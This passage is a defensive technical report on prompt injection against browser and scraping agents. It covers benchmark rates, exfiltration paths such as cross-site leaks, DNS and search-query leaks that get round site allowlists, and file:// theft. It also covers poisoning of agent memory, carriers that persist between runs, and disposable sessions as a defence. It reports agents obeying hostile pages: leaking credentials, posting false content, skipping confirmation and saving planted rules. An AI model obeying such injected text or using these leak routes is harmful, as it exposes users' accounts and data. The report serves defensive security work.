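| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents, 129 scenarios (The Decoder) | An adaptive attacker | 0% |

The rows measure different things. In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5, the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of all attempts succeeded. That is roughly 30 to 45 successes out of somewhere between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher. The Gray Swan figures instead show how often an attacker had succeeded by the tenth or the hundredth attempt.

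The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 38% of cases with 10 attempts and in over 99% with 100. The measured rates were 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and nearly always fail in others. An average rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular agent will do on a particular page.

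Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to injection, including in browser use. It lists the browser result under tests against adaptive attackers, so the result is stronger evidence than a zero on a fixed list of old attacks. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). They are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them, and future attackers will choose differently. When Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to published defences, most of the attack success rates that had been near zero did not stay there.

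Hijack rates also depend on safeguards, the filters and checks that a developer puts around a model. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tests with them on by default. VentureBeat's headline about the Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, gave a hijack rate of 31% for the browser agent before safeguards engaged. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. An operator who connects the same model to a home-made scraping harness may not have all of those safeguards, so the published rate may not apply to that agent.

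Other developers publish less on the subject. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and included no browser test. Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Meta published results on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks, but no card for a closed model. An operator choosing between developers on this point would have to run its own tests.

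### From test results to real incidents

A low success rate can still matter to a scraper because it reads so many pages. The price agent opens 73,000 pages a year. If one page that it reads every night carries an injection that works 0.6% of the time, the rate for closed models in the summary experiment, the agent will obey about twice a year on average. A person who visited the same page once would almost certainly notice nothing. Several hostile pages in the same run would raise the risk further. Because the site's owner can rewrite the text between visits, the success rates for repeated attempts are more relevant than the rate for a single attempt.

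Multiplying the number of affected pages by the rate at which agents obey them doesn't give an estimate of real incidents. Khodayari and colleagues found 9,676 affected pages, and their models obeyed in 1.6% of runs, which gives about 150. But the number of incidents also depends on how often agents read each page, which may range from never to a million times.

The 1.6% rate doesn't apply to the web either. The experiment weighted its 100 different injections equally, whereas a few templates account for most cases on the web. It also used only one task and a particular mix of models, a quarter of which were small. Using a rate from a system card instead would make the estimate worse, because those tests use strong attackers who adapt, while most injections on the web are stock phrases that someone pasted in and left there.

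Nor is every act of obedience an incident of the same kind. When a model returns random numbers, the price agent's table has a bad row that the operator may catch the next morning. A model that obeys a demand for money does no harm if the agent has no means of payment. In general, the number of harmful incidents depends on

number of reads × share of reads with hostile text × chance of obeying × chance that the agent can carry out the harmful act,

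where each factor has to describe the same agents and the same pages. The published figures describe different ones.

None of these researchers had records from agents in everyday use, which would give a direct answer. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which the attack on AI advertising reviewers worked against a system in use. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, claims that Zscaler's two campaigns caused financial losses, but the text is AI-generated and goes further than its source. Zscaler reported payments only from its own test agent. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks.

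An operator can learn more from the pages that the agent visits. The price agent's harness could save what the model reads each night and search it for the common templates and for text that human visitors can't see. Since 54 templates cover 95% of the known cases, the search would take little compute, and it would find the kind of text that is most common on the web today. It would miss new text that a shop owner writes for this particular agent.

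## What can a compromised run reach while it is running?

When a model obeys a hostile page, the damage depends on what the run can read, what it can change and whom it can contact. The price agent can open the operator's mail if it runs in their everyday browser, where they are logged in to webmail, but it can't open anyone's mail from an empty browser that visits only public shop pages.

### Four paths for data

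Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks that the security company carried out on several agentic browsers. It doesn't name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. The attacks move data along four paths between the agent's conversation (which includes its context window), the servers of outside companies such as the model's provider, the websites that hold the user's private data, and the rest of the internet.

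- INJECTION brings a stranger's text into the conversation. Any tool that fetches a page or opens an untrusted file does this.
- CTX_IN, short for "context in", brings private data from the user's websites into the conversation, for instance when the agent opens the user's mailbox. If an outside company runs the model, that company receives the data too.
- REV_CTX_IN, or "reverse context in", runs the other way. The agent uses something from the conversation to change the user's websites or browser state, as when it logs the user in to a site.
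- CTX_OUT, or "context out", sends data from the conversation to an outside party in a web request.

With INJECTION alone, an attacker can falsify what the agent reports. Trail of Bits planted text in a PDF and a GitHub snippet, and got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. With both INJECTION and CTX_OUT, the attacker can steal the conversation. If the agent also has CTX_IN, the attacker can steal whatever the agent can fetch from the user's accounts.

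The price agent needs INJECTION because it has to read strangers' pages, and some form of CTX_OUT because opening a page means sending a request. It doesn't need the user's private data, so its operator can remove CTX_IN without losing anything.

### How a hostile page reaches the user's accounts

Trail of Bits combined three of the paths into an attack it calls a cross-site data leak. If the price agent ran in the operator's everyday browser, the attack would work as follows.

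1. The agent opens a hostile shop page, and the attacker's text enters the context window (INJECTION).
2. The model follows the text and opens a second site, where the operator is logged in. The browser attaches the operator's cookies, as it does on every visit to that site.
3. The second site's server recognises the cookies and returns the operator's private page. The harness captures it for the model (CTX_IN).
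4. The model puts a private detail from that page into a web address and opens the address, which delivers the detail to the attacker (CTX_OUT).

In the demonstration, the attack stole the user's name from the greeting on a site where they were logged in. An attacker could take a message or an order the same way.

The attack resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The same-origin policy normally keeps the hostile page from reading the reply, but an agent reads it as part of its work and can then pass it on.

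Sometimes the malicious content and the private data are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages and sent them out.

Many products give their agents the access that such attacks require. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. In all of them, the agent could see pages as the logged-in user saw them, though ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode first required the user to choose a logged-in setting. Two of the agents could read a password that the page displayed as dots. The researchers used Atlas to steal data across origins. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also had the necessary access, but their models refused the simple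 instructions in the test. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack.

A more determined attacker may get further with the models that refused. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch, and the firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four injection techniques that could extract a user's private information from Gmail.

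### BioShocking

In June 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, which worked on all six products LayerX tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX asked each agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learned that the usual rules did not apply in the game. For the last step, the agent had to open another address and copy the text it found there. The user was logged in to GitHub, and the address redirected to a private repository containing SSH credentials, which give access to a remote computer.

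LayerX reported its findings to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to its list, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic's patch failed. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond.

LayerX sells browser security, so it has an interest in alarming results, and it does not say how many attempts each product took. Its findings were five to eight months old when it published them and predate models such as Opus 5. The user in the test had asked the agent to win the game. Nobody would ask that of a price agent, so a hostile shop would need another pretext, perhaps a puzzle that unlocks a discount. The attack also depended on the user's GitHub login. In an empty browser, the redirect to a private repository would have led to an error or a login page.

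### Why opening a page is enough to send data out

When a browser opens a page, it sends the page's address to the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log these addresses. An attacker can therefore have the agent open an address on the attacker's site with stolen text added to it, then read the text in the server's log. The page doesn't have to exist, because the server receives the address either way. A rule against filling in forms or uploading files would not prevent this leak, because the agent only has to open an address.

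Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recalls that this kind of leak was reported to OpenAI in early 2023, in an exploit that took data from ChatGPT without the user clicking anything. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had the same flaw. Loading an image also sends an address to a server, so Microsoft fixed the flaw that May by restricting image loading.

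Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites makes a leak harder, but Trail of Bits found two ways around such limits. In the first, the agent put the stolen data in the name of a non-existent subdomain of an approved site and tried to open it. Before a browser can contact a site, it must look up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of host names. If the lookup is unencrypted, anyone who can watch that traffic can read the data, even though the page never loads. In the second, the agent entered the data into Google Search along with very rare search terms. The attacker could then find the query in Google Search Console, a service that shows site owners which searches led to their pages.

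OpenAI has built a check called Safe Url for leaks of this kind. It is designed to detect when a request would send information the assistant learned in the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The price agent runs unattended, so it could use only the second option.

### What leaks from the context window

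An attacker can also steal data that the agent read earlier in the run, without sending it to another site first. Wang and colleagues measured this with synthetic pages. The agent did a task for the user on a page with private data, such as an email account, and then went to a page from another origin that contained the attacker's text. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page.

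Handwritten attack texts on a second page got GPT-5.4, running in the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS, to leak private data from an earlier page. They succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs when the second page imitated Reddit, depending on the kind of private data, and in 81% to 100% when it imitated a Google Form. The form was probably more effective because people expect to enter data in a form, and because a form's owner controls the whole page, while an attacker on Reddit controls only a post or a comment. Without the attacker's text, the agent leaked nothing from the earlier page.

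An empty browser doesn't prevent this, because the data enters the context window during the run. For the price agent, most of that data is public, but the collection as a whole may not be. A malicious shop owner could learn which products and rival shops the operator is watching, and could read the operator's instruction, including any password in it.

### Changes to accounts and browser state

A compromised agent can also act on other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that an agent with access to a second site could fill in and submit forms there in the user's name. CyberScoop reports on a flaw that allowed an attacker to make Comet take over a password manager the user was already signed in to. The agent could then change settings and passwords or extract secrets while the user saw only harmless output. Perplexity fixed the flaw in February 2026.

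Trail of Bits' login attack logs the user in to the attacker's account. Some services let people log in with an emailed link instead of a password, and anyone who opens the link enters the account. The attacker requests such a link for their own account and places it on a web page with an injected instruction. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent opens the link and logs the browser in to the attacker's account. The user may not notice and may later enter private information there, which the attacker can read.

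This attack could also falsify a price table. Some shops show different prices to members or to customers in certain regions, so an agent logged in to an account the attacker chose may record prices that the operator's customers would never see. The attack also works in an empty browser, because the attacker supplies the login.

The attacker can also fill the user's browser history with illegal sites, because some agentic browsers automatically record the pages the agent opens and others give the agent a tool for adding entries. The history may give no sign that the user didn't choose to open these sites. The entries can remain after the run if the browser keeps its state.

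### Agents with and without the user's session

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that run in different places. An agent in a browser extension works in the user's own browser, with the user's logins. A local clean-browser agent starts a new browser on the user's computer, without those logins but usually with access to the computer's files. A remote agent runs on another machine and can reach neither the user's existing logins nor their files, although some remote services can save a login from one session to the next.

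The researchers built a city guide website where visitors could leave comments, posted hostile comments and images on it, and gave the agents ordinary tasks such as summarising the page. They tested nine kinds of attack. Five require something from the browser or computer, such as a login, a saved password, access to files, or earlier permission to use the camera. The other four work against every type of agent. They make the agent stop early, repeat an action forever, go to a different website or return false information.

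The extension, Do Browser, gave the attacker the most. It joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on. It also revealed a Facebook password that the browser had filled in and sent it to the attacker's server, and it posted a false confession of theft on Twitter. (The researchers used test accounts.)

Browser Use, the clean-browser agent, had no logins to exploit, but it opened the computer's hosts file, which matches host names to network addresses, and sent its contents to the attacker's server. The remote agent OpenOperator reloaded a page for several minutes until it crashed. OpenAI's Operator, another remote agent, described New York City instead of summarising the page.

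Operator usually asked for confirmation before it posted anything, which made some attacks much harder. But when the user said they would be away and asked it to handle the task "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment without asking. People who run unattended scrapers give them much the same instruction.

In further tests of Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Shapira and colleagues tried each attack 20 times on each model. Attacks that stopped the agent or sent it elsewhere succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts, and attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded in 80% to 100%. The researchers sometimes reworded the more complex attacks for a particular model. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The list of what each type of agent can reach is less dated, because it depends on the browser and the computer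 and hardly at all on the model.

### False records and unfinished runs

The most direct harm to a scraper is false data in its results table. The attacker needs no login, file or secret, and no suspicious request leaves the computer, because the agent delivers the false data through its normal output. While the hostile text is in the context window, the model may also follow it when scraping the next shops, or change earlier rows if its tools allow that.

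Missing data is easier to notice. If the agent stops after the twelfth page, the table lacks data from the other 188, and a row count will show it. If the agent gets stuck in an endless loop, the operator also pays for every call to the model until something ends the run.

### Local files and keys

A browser can display files on the computer where it runs, through addresses that begin with `file://`. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows how an attacker could use this in Comet. The researchers sent a calendar invitation with hostile text below a long blank space. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it went to the attacker's website and from there to the computer's folders. It searched for a file of credentials (a dummy one in the test), opened it, and sent the contents to the attacker's site as part of a URL. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning, but only after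 it had sent the data.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw in October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to `file://` addresses, a restriction that holds even when the model is fooled. Zenity Labs confirmed in February 2026 that the fix worked.

According to Zenity Labs, such an attack could find configuration files and API keys, among other things. A scraping agent often has at least one key, which the harness uses to call the model. Developers usually store keys in a configuration file or in environment variables, which are settings a program receives from the operating system when it starts. The model doesn't need to see the key, and a web page has no normal way to read it from the browser. But if the agent has a tool that runs commands or opens files, as the research agent in Saxton's test did, an attacker can try to make the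 agent fetch the key and send it out in a web address.

A browser normally inherits the environment variables of the harness that starts it, unless the developer removes them. An attacker who takes over the browser through a flaw in its code may therefore find keys in those variables without having to fool the model. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, which makes such a takeover easier.

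### Internal network addresses

A computer in an office can usually open addresses that outsiders can't, such as a printer's settings page or a sales dashboard that has no password because only staff can reach it. An attacker who controls the price agent's actions can make it open these pages and send out what it reads. LayerX warns that the redirect in its puzzle could have led to internal tools, although its test went only to GitHub. Using an empty browser doesn't protect internal pages that require no login, because access to them depends on the computer's place in the network.

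The same problem exists on rented cloud servers, many of which can get temporary keys to the operator's cloud account from a fixed internal address. Current versions of the service at that address generally require a special header that an ordinary page load doesn't include. Some older configurations don't require the header, so opening the right address can display a key.

### The price agent in two browsers

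In both cases in the table, the agent runs on the operator's own computer. The empty browser starts with no saved state, and the operator has not given the agent a login.

| What an attacker may reach | In the operator's everyday browser | In an empty browser |
|---|---|---|
| The price table | False or missing rows | The same |
| The context window | The instruction, the list of shops and the pages read so far | The same |
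| The operator's accounts | Private data and actions on any site where the operator is logged in | Nothing |
| Saved passwords and form data | Whatever the browser fills in on a page | Nothing |
| Camera and microphone | Available on sites that already have permission | No saved permission |
| Browser state | New history entries, and logins to the attacker's accounts | The same, but only in this session's state |
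| Local files | Any file that the browser or the agent's tools can open | The same |
| Keys in the agent's environment | Exposed if the agent can run commands or read files, or if the attacker takes over the browser | The same |
| Internal network addresses | Pages without a login, and pages where the operator is logged in | Pages without a login |
| Outside websites | Any site that the network allows, which is enough to send data out | The same |

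## What can carry a compromise into the next run?

A hostile page can affect a later run only if it leaves something behind and the later run reads it. For the price agent, the possible carriers are the browser profile, the download folder, the agent memory and the price table.

### Logins, site data and permissions

Trail of Bits demonstrated two attacks that can leave lasting traces in a browser profile. One logs the browser in to an attacker's account, and the other adds false entries to its history. The other routes through browser state are possible given how browsers work, but the argument for them isn't based on tests with agents.

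A login carries over to the next run as a cookie in the browser profile. If Monday's run ends logged in to an attacker's account at a shop, Tuesday's run opens the shop logged in to the same account. Tuesday's pages may contain no hostile text, but the agent records the prices that the shop shows to that account, and nothing in the log looks wrong. This continues until the cookie expires, the server ends the login or someone deletes the cookie. Deleting the cookie doesn't undo changes the agent made in an account, because those are stored on the site's server.

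Agents are easily persuaded to log in. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied real web pages and added a pop-up that presented a login as necessary and led to a login page the attacker controlled. On average across the models tested, the agent entered private information there in 86% of attempts, although the user's task didn't require a login. The experiment didn't measure whether logins lasted. To keep an agent logged in to the attacker's account, a page would also have to supply the login details, as the emailed link did in Trail of Bits' attack.

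Data in local storage or IndexedDB reaches the model only if a page displays it. A hostile shop gains little from storing an injection this way, since it can send the same text every night. But it could use a stored identifier to recognise the returning agent and show the injection only to that agent.

The risk is more serious when an honest shop has a security flaw. A stranger's script could run once on the shop's site and add a hostile sentence to the list of recently viewed products stored in the browser. If the shop's pages display that list, the sentence will reach the model in later runs, even after the shop has fixed the flaw. An altered file in the browser's cache can have a similar effect. Clearing the site's data or deleting the profile removes both the sentence and the file.

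A service worker has more power, because it can answer the site's page requests itself. The browser keeps the worker after the page closes and starts it again on the next visit. An attacker who briefly controlled a shop's server could install a worker that kept showing the agent altered prices until the browser replaced it with a clean version. A reviewer couldn't install one with text alone, since browsers accept a service worker only as a script file from the site's own origin. Deleting the profile removes the worker too.

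A saved permission applies whenever the site requests access again, until someone resets it or deletes the profile. In the attack by Shapira and colleagues that switched on a user's camera, the site already had permission. Location permission probably matters most for the price agent, because some shops vary their prices by region.

Downloaded files are different because they usually sit in a folder outside the profile. A file does nothing until a program opens it. But if the harness gives the model every price list it finds in the download folder, the model may read Monday's hostile file on Tuesday. Deleting the browser profile leaves the file where it is. (Playwright normally deletes a browser context's downloads when the context closes, but not the copies that the harness has saved elsewhere.)

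### One profile for several customers

A company that runs browser agents for many customers may keep a pool of open browsers and lend one to each job. tianpan.co's *Browser Agent Session Bleed* explains that this saves the several seconds a new browser needs to start. But a browser can return to the pool with the last customer's logins still in it.

Suppose the operator of the price agent works for several retailers, and one of them provides a login to a wholesaler's site. The agent logs in, finishes the job and returns the browser to the pool. On the next retailer's job, the agent opens the same site in that browser, which is still logged in, and copies the first retailer's negotiated prices into the second retailer's table. The log shows only successful page loads and actions.

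This happens without an attacker, but a shared profile also makes attacks worse. A hostile page in the second retailer's job could send the agent into the first retailer's account. If the browser were logged in to an attacker's account, every later customer who used it would inherit that login.

Clearing only cookies between jobs leaves other data behind. According to tianpan.co, most home-made reset routines also clear local storage and IndexedDB but miss service workers' caches, the ordinary cache, extension data, saved form data and downloads. The post, on a personal blog, gives no figures or named incidents, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. The mechanism needs little proof, though, because browsers store logins so that later sessions can reuse them. Playwright's browser contexts keep customers' sessions separate as long as the operator creates a new context for each job.

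### Direct changes to stored context

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested how web agents behave when an attacker has altered what they store. They write the agent's context at step t as

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ),

where pₜ is the user's prompt, dₜ the data from web pages and other outside sources, k fixed knowledge such as the system prompt, and hₜ the stored history. Indirect prompt injection changes dₜ. Memory injection adds the attacker's text δₕ to the history instead:

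c* = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ ⊕ δₕ).

The researchers used two agents, both running on GPT-4o with a smaller model for some of the browsing. Browser-use chooses each step based on the task and its stored record. Agent-E first writes a plan, which a second component carries out. Agent-E keeps no history between runs, so the researchers inserted the attacker's steps into the plan for the current run. The experiment therefore measures how agents respond to corrupted context, not how long the corruption lasts.

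In the main comparison, the agents worked on 45 web tasks while the attacker tried to get the user's name, address and date of birth sent to an outside site. Without defences, injections through web pages and injections into stored context both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Patlan and colleagues then tagged web content, told the model that such content was only data, and added safety rules to the system prompt. Attacks through pages became much less successful, but a single change to the stored context still succeeded in 46% of cases with Agent-E and 63% with Browser-use. This is probably because the tags mark web pages as untrusted, while the altered plan or history reaches the model without a tag.

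These rates are for the most carefully written injections, which connected the user's task to the theft through a plausible middle step. In a recipe search, for instance, the false plan had the agent find restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to find the nearest one, and send the address to the attacker. Instructions unrelated to the task succeeded in only 19% of cases with Browser-use.

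In a separate test on Agent-E, instructions that fitted the task changed the agent's answer to 94.7% of opinion questions but only 18.7% of factual ones. A price is a fact the agent can check on the page, which offers some protection, but a false hint about which of two displayed prices to record would be harder to check.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The attacker also needed access to the agent's storage. Patlan and colleagues mention exposed databases, outside storage services and malicious browser extensions as ways to get it, but a shop owner normally has none of these. *MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Its attacks placed text and images directly in the memory of web agents with GPT-5-family models, and reached success rates of up to 99.15%.

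### Web pages that plant a memory

Without access to the storage, a shop owner has to get the agent to save the hostile text itself. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe the saving step as

Mⱼ₊₁ = F(Mⱼ, Cⱼ),

where Mⱼ is the memory before session j, Cⱼ the record of that session, and F the agent's normal procedure for updating its memory. A page that the agent reads becomes part of Cⱼ. Whether its text reaches the next session depends on what F keeps.

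In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the memory kept the raw history. When a model first condensed the history into lessons, the rate fell to between 3% and 15%, depending on the method. Summarizing removes much of the hostile text, but sometimes turns it into a rule that looks like the agent's own.

One of the memory designs kept only the most recent part of the history, so older text dropped out. The attacker got around this by injecting an instruction to revisit the hostile page before each action, which added a fresh copy of the text to the history. The text was still there after more than 20 rounds, while ordinary injections had disappeared. This attack works only while the agent can reach the page.

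The other design was a database of 3,000 entries, and the agent retrieved the ones most similar to its current task. The agent first went through 300 rounds of tasks that led it to the hostile content. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that removing duplicate entries would defeat an attack that needs hundreds of copies. Repeated exposure is more plausible for a scraper than for most agents, though. If the price agent read 30 listings by the same hostile seller every night, it would reach 300 exposures in ten days.

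A planted memory can also take effect on a different site. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026), agents did one task on a simulated shop or forum and later did a related task on another site. The hostile text from the first site contained an instruction to open an address that would buy a product or post a fake review. A rule that limits the agent to the sites needed for its current task might not stop this, because the second task requires the second site.

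When the text told GPT-5-mini to act if it ran into difficulties, the agent obeyed in 3.6% of later tasks. The rate rose to 32.5% when the researchers made the browser unreliable by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing scrolling and scrambling typed text. They also raised the limit from 15 steps to 37, so part of the increase may come from more chances to obey. But even in a normal browser, GPT-5.2 obeyed in 22.3% of tasks when the text imitated an urgent system message.

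For these tests, the researchers wrote the hostile text directly into the record of the first task. This shortcut matters little when the memory stores everything the agent has seen, as it did here. It would matter much more for the price agent's file of hints, because the model chooses what to save there and might not save the hostile text.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would save a seller's instruction to memory and follow it in a later session. An image on a test web page asked the agent, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 5.5, to remember to rank the seller's product first in future, although the product had the lowest score. The researchers then started a new session that carried over the agent's own memory but not the page or the old conversation. The agent had saved the rule in 52.5% of cases and put the product first in 40%, compared with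 2.5% after an image without the instruction. The same request in plain text gave similar results.

This is good evidence that a shop page can plant a lasting preference in a current agent, although it covers only one agent and one set of artificial pages. *MemHarmBench* also contains a larger study in which agents followed a planted rule more often, in 59% to 76% of cases. Those rates count only cases where the agent had already saved the rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, so the price agent would have less reason to save such a rule.

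Commercial assistants with memory have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes outside content that got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user. Those facts could influence answers after the source was gone.

Planted memories can last for many sessions and multiply. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text once to the result of an agent's tool call, then followed the agent through later tasks with each of five memory systems. A scraping agent also receives its pages through tools, though tool results aren't necessarily web pages. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a simple attack text, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in a later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When a second model improved the text for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

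In the runs with the simple text, all five systems made new copies of the hostile text. When the agent retrieved hostile text in a later task, at least some of it came from these copies in 18% to 40% of cases. An operator who finds a hostile entry and deletes only that one may therefore leave others behind. It is safer to restore a copy of the memory from before the hostile visit, if one exists, or to delete the whole file.

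A fuller memory weakened the attack but didn't stop it. When the researchers loaded about 50 harmless conversations into memory before the attack, hostile text still affected later tasks in four of the five systems. In the worst case, 45% of runs had at least one affected task, but only about 5% of all later tasks were affected. So an agent can behave normally for many nights between failures.

### Instructions in the scraped table

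The price table is meant to be kept after the run, and a hostile shop can write to it through any free-text field. Suppose a seller puts an instruction to AI readers in a product's name. The price agent doesn't follow the instruction, but it copies the name into the table, as the operator asked. The next morning, another model reads the table to write a summary for the sales team, and the seller's instruction enters that model's context window.

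Hostile text in the table can reach the second model even if the operator has destroyed the browser, cleared the first model's context window and kept no file of hints, because the harness passes the table on as data. Misleading the second model may also do more harm. The price agent has no login, but a program that reads its table might send email or change prices in the operator's own shop. If the harness shows yesterday's rows to the price agent, the text can also return to the first model.

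Text fields such as product names, stock messages and notes can carry instructions into the next run. A numeric column can't, but it can still carry a false price into later comparisons. A table in a shared database may also reach many readers. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) makes this point about agent memory, which companies often share between users or services, so one hostile entry can influence many tasks.

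This chain, from a shop page through a price table to a second model, is best treated as possible. Researchers have demonstrated its parts by showing that models follow instructions in the data their tools return, but the success rates above come from other settings. The rate for a particular table would depend on its fields, the second model and any checks between the table and that model.

### What removes each carrier

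In the table, "neither" means that the carrier survives both the deletion of the browser profile and the clearing of the context window.

| Carrier | When it takes effect again | What removes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to an attacker's account | When the agent visits that site | Deleting the browser profile | Login demonstrated; effect on a later run possible |
| Another customer's login | When a later job visits that site | Deleting the browser profile | Normal browser behaviour |
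| Local storage, IndexedDB and cache | When a page uses the stored data | Deleting the browser profile | Possible |
| Service worker | When the agent opens a page on that site | Deleting the browser profile | Possible |
| Permission | When the site asks to use the camera, location or notifications | Deleting the browser profile | Misuse of an existing permission demonstrated |
| False history entry | When someone reads the history | Deleting the browser profile | Demonstrated |
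| Page text in the context window | At every step until the harness drops it | Clearing the context window | Demonstrated |
| Saved record of earlier sessions | When the harness loads it again | Neither; the operator must delete the record | Demonstrated |
| Hints and other agent memory | When the harness gives them to the model | Neither; the operator must delete every copy | Demonstrated with web pages |
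| Downloaded file | When a program opens it | Neither, if it is outside the profile; the operator must delete the file | Possible |
| Instruction in the price table | When a model reads the row | Neither; the operator must remove the text from the table and its copies | Possible |
| Changed settings in an online account | When someone uses the account | Neither; someone must reverse the change | Possible for later runs |

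## How does a disposable session work, and how often should it be replaced?

A disposable session removes anything in the browser profile that could carry an attack forward. The harness destroys the profile routinely, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. The operator still has to decide how many pages to visit before destroying the profile, and what else to destroy with it.

### The life cycle of a session

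Suppose the operator of the price agent splits the 200 pages into sessions of ten. Each session goes through five steps.

1. Create: the harness starts a browser with no earlier state and sets a time limit for the session.
2. Load: the harness supplies only what the job needs, which is the instruction, the ten addresses and perhaps a cookie that sets the currency to euros.
3. Browse: the agent opens the pages and finds the prices.
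4. Export: the harness copies the new rows to the price table, which is outside the session.
5. Destroy: the harness closes the browser, deletes its state and clears the model's context window.

The currency cookie should come from a file that the operator made in advance. If the harness saves the browser's cookies after each session and loads them into the next one, the sessions are persistent in practice, even though each starts in a new browser. Playwright loads such files with the setting `--storage-state`, and it cannot distinguish a file the operator prepared from one saved by an earlier session.

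If the harness waits until the end of the session to export its rows, a crash on the ninth page loses eight good rows. Exporting each row immediately avoids this, but it also puts rows from failed sessions in the table. The harness should therefore label every row with its session, so that the operator can remove all the rows from a suspicious session together.

The last step has to happen even when the others go wrong. In Python, developers can put the command that ends the session in a `finally` block, which runs whether the code before it succeeded or failed. The sample code in *Managing Browser Sessions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), does this. But a `finally` block doesn't run if the computer loses power or the operating system kills the harness, so something outside the harness has to enforce the time limit. AgentCore Browser, the AWS service that rents out browsers for agents, ends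 each session itself when the limit expires. On the operator's own computer, the harness can delete any leftover temporary profiles whenever it starts.

Some commands that appear to end a session leave the browser running. Playwright's command-line tool can attach to a browser that is already open, and its `detach` command ends the tool's session without closing that browser or clearing its cookies. An operator who relies on disposal should check that it happened, for instance by listing the sessions still active after the run.

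### The argument for a separate browser

Trail of Bits recommends isolation as a measure that developers of agentic browsers can take quickly. It advises against letting an agent's tools log in as the user or access the user's data. It recommends running the tools in a separate browser, or in a minimal browser engine inside a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running software. The tools then can't reuse or set the user's cookies, read or change the browsing history, or open the user's local storage.

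A disposable session closes two of the four data paths. CTX_IN no longer brings the user's private pages into the conversation, and REV_CTX_IN no longer lets the agent change the user's browser state. INJECTION stays open because the shop's text still reaches the model, and CTX_OUT stays open because the agent can still open a URL that contains data from the conversation.

Trail of Bits calls the measure restrictive because the agent can't use services where the user is already logged in. The user can restore some of this access by logging in again inside the separate browser, but this adds friction. The restriction doesn't affect an agent that reads public shop pages.

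The advice is to keep the browser separate from the user, but it doesn't limit how long that browser can be used. An operator could follow it with a dedicated scraping browser whose profile is two years old. That browser would contain none of the operator's logins, but it could contain a login to an attacker's account or another customer's login from an earlier job. Starting with an empty browser protects the operator's accounts during the run, and destroying its state afterwards protects later runs. The argument for destroying the state is based on how browsers store data.

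### Contexts, processes, containers and microVMs

An operator can start a fresh session at four levels. The lightest is a new browser context inside a running browser. The next is a new browser process with a temporary profile, which the harness deletes when the process ends. The third is a container, which gives the browser its own view of files and processes but uses the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to the hardware. The fourth is a microVM, which has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware.

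| Level | What disappears at the end | What it still shares with other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Browser context | Cookies, site storage, cache, service workers and permissions of that context | The browser process, the computer's files, the network |
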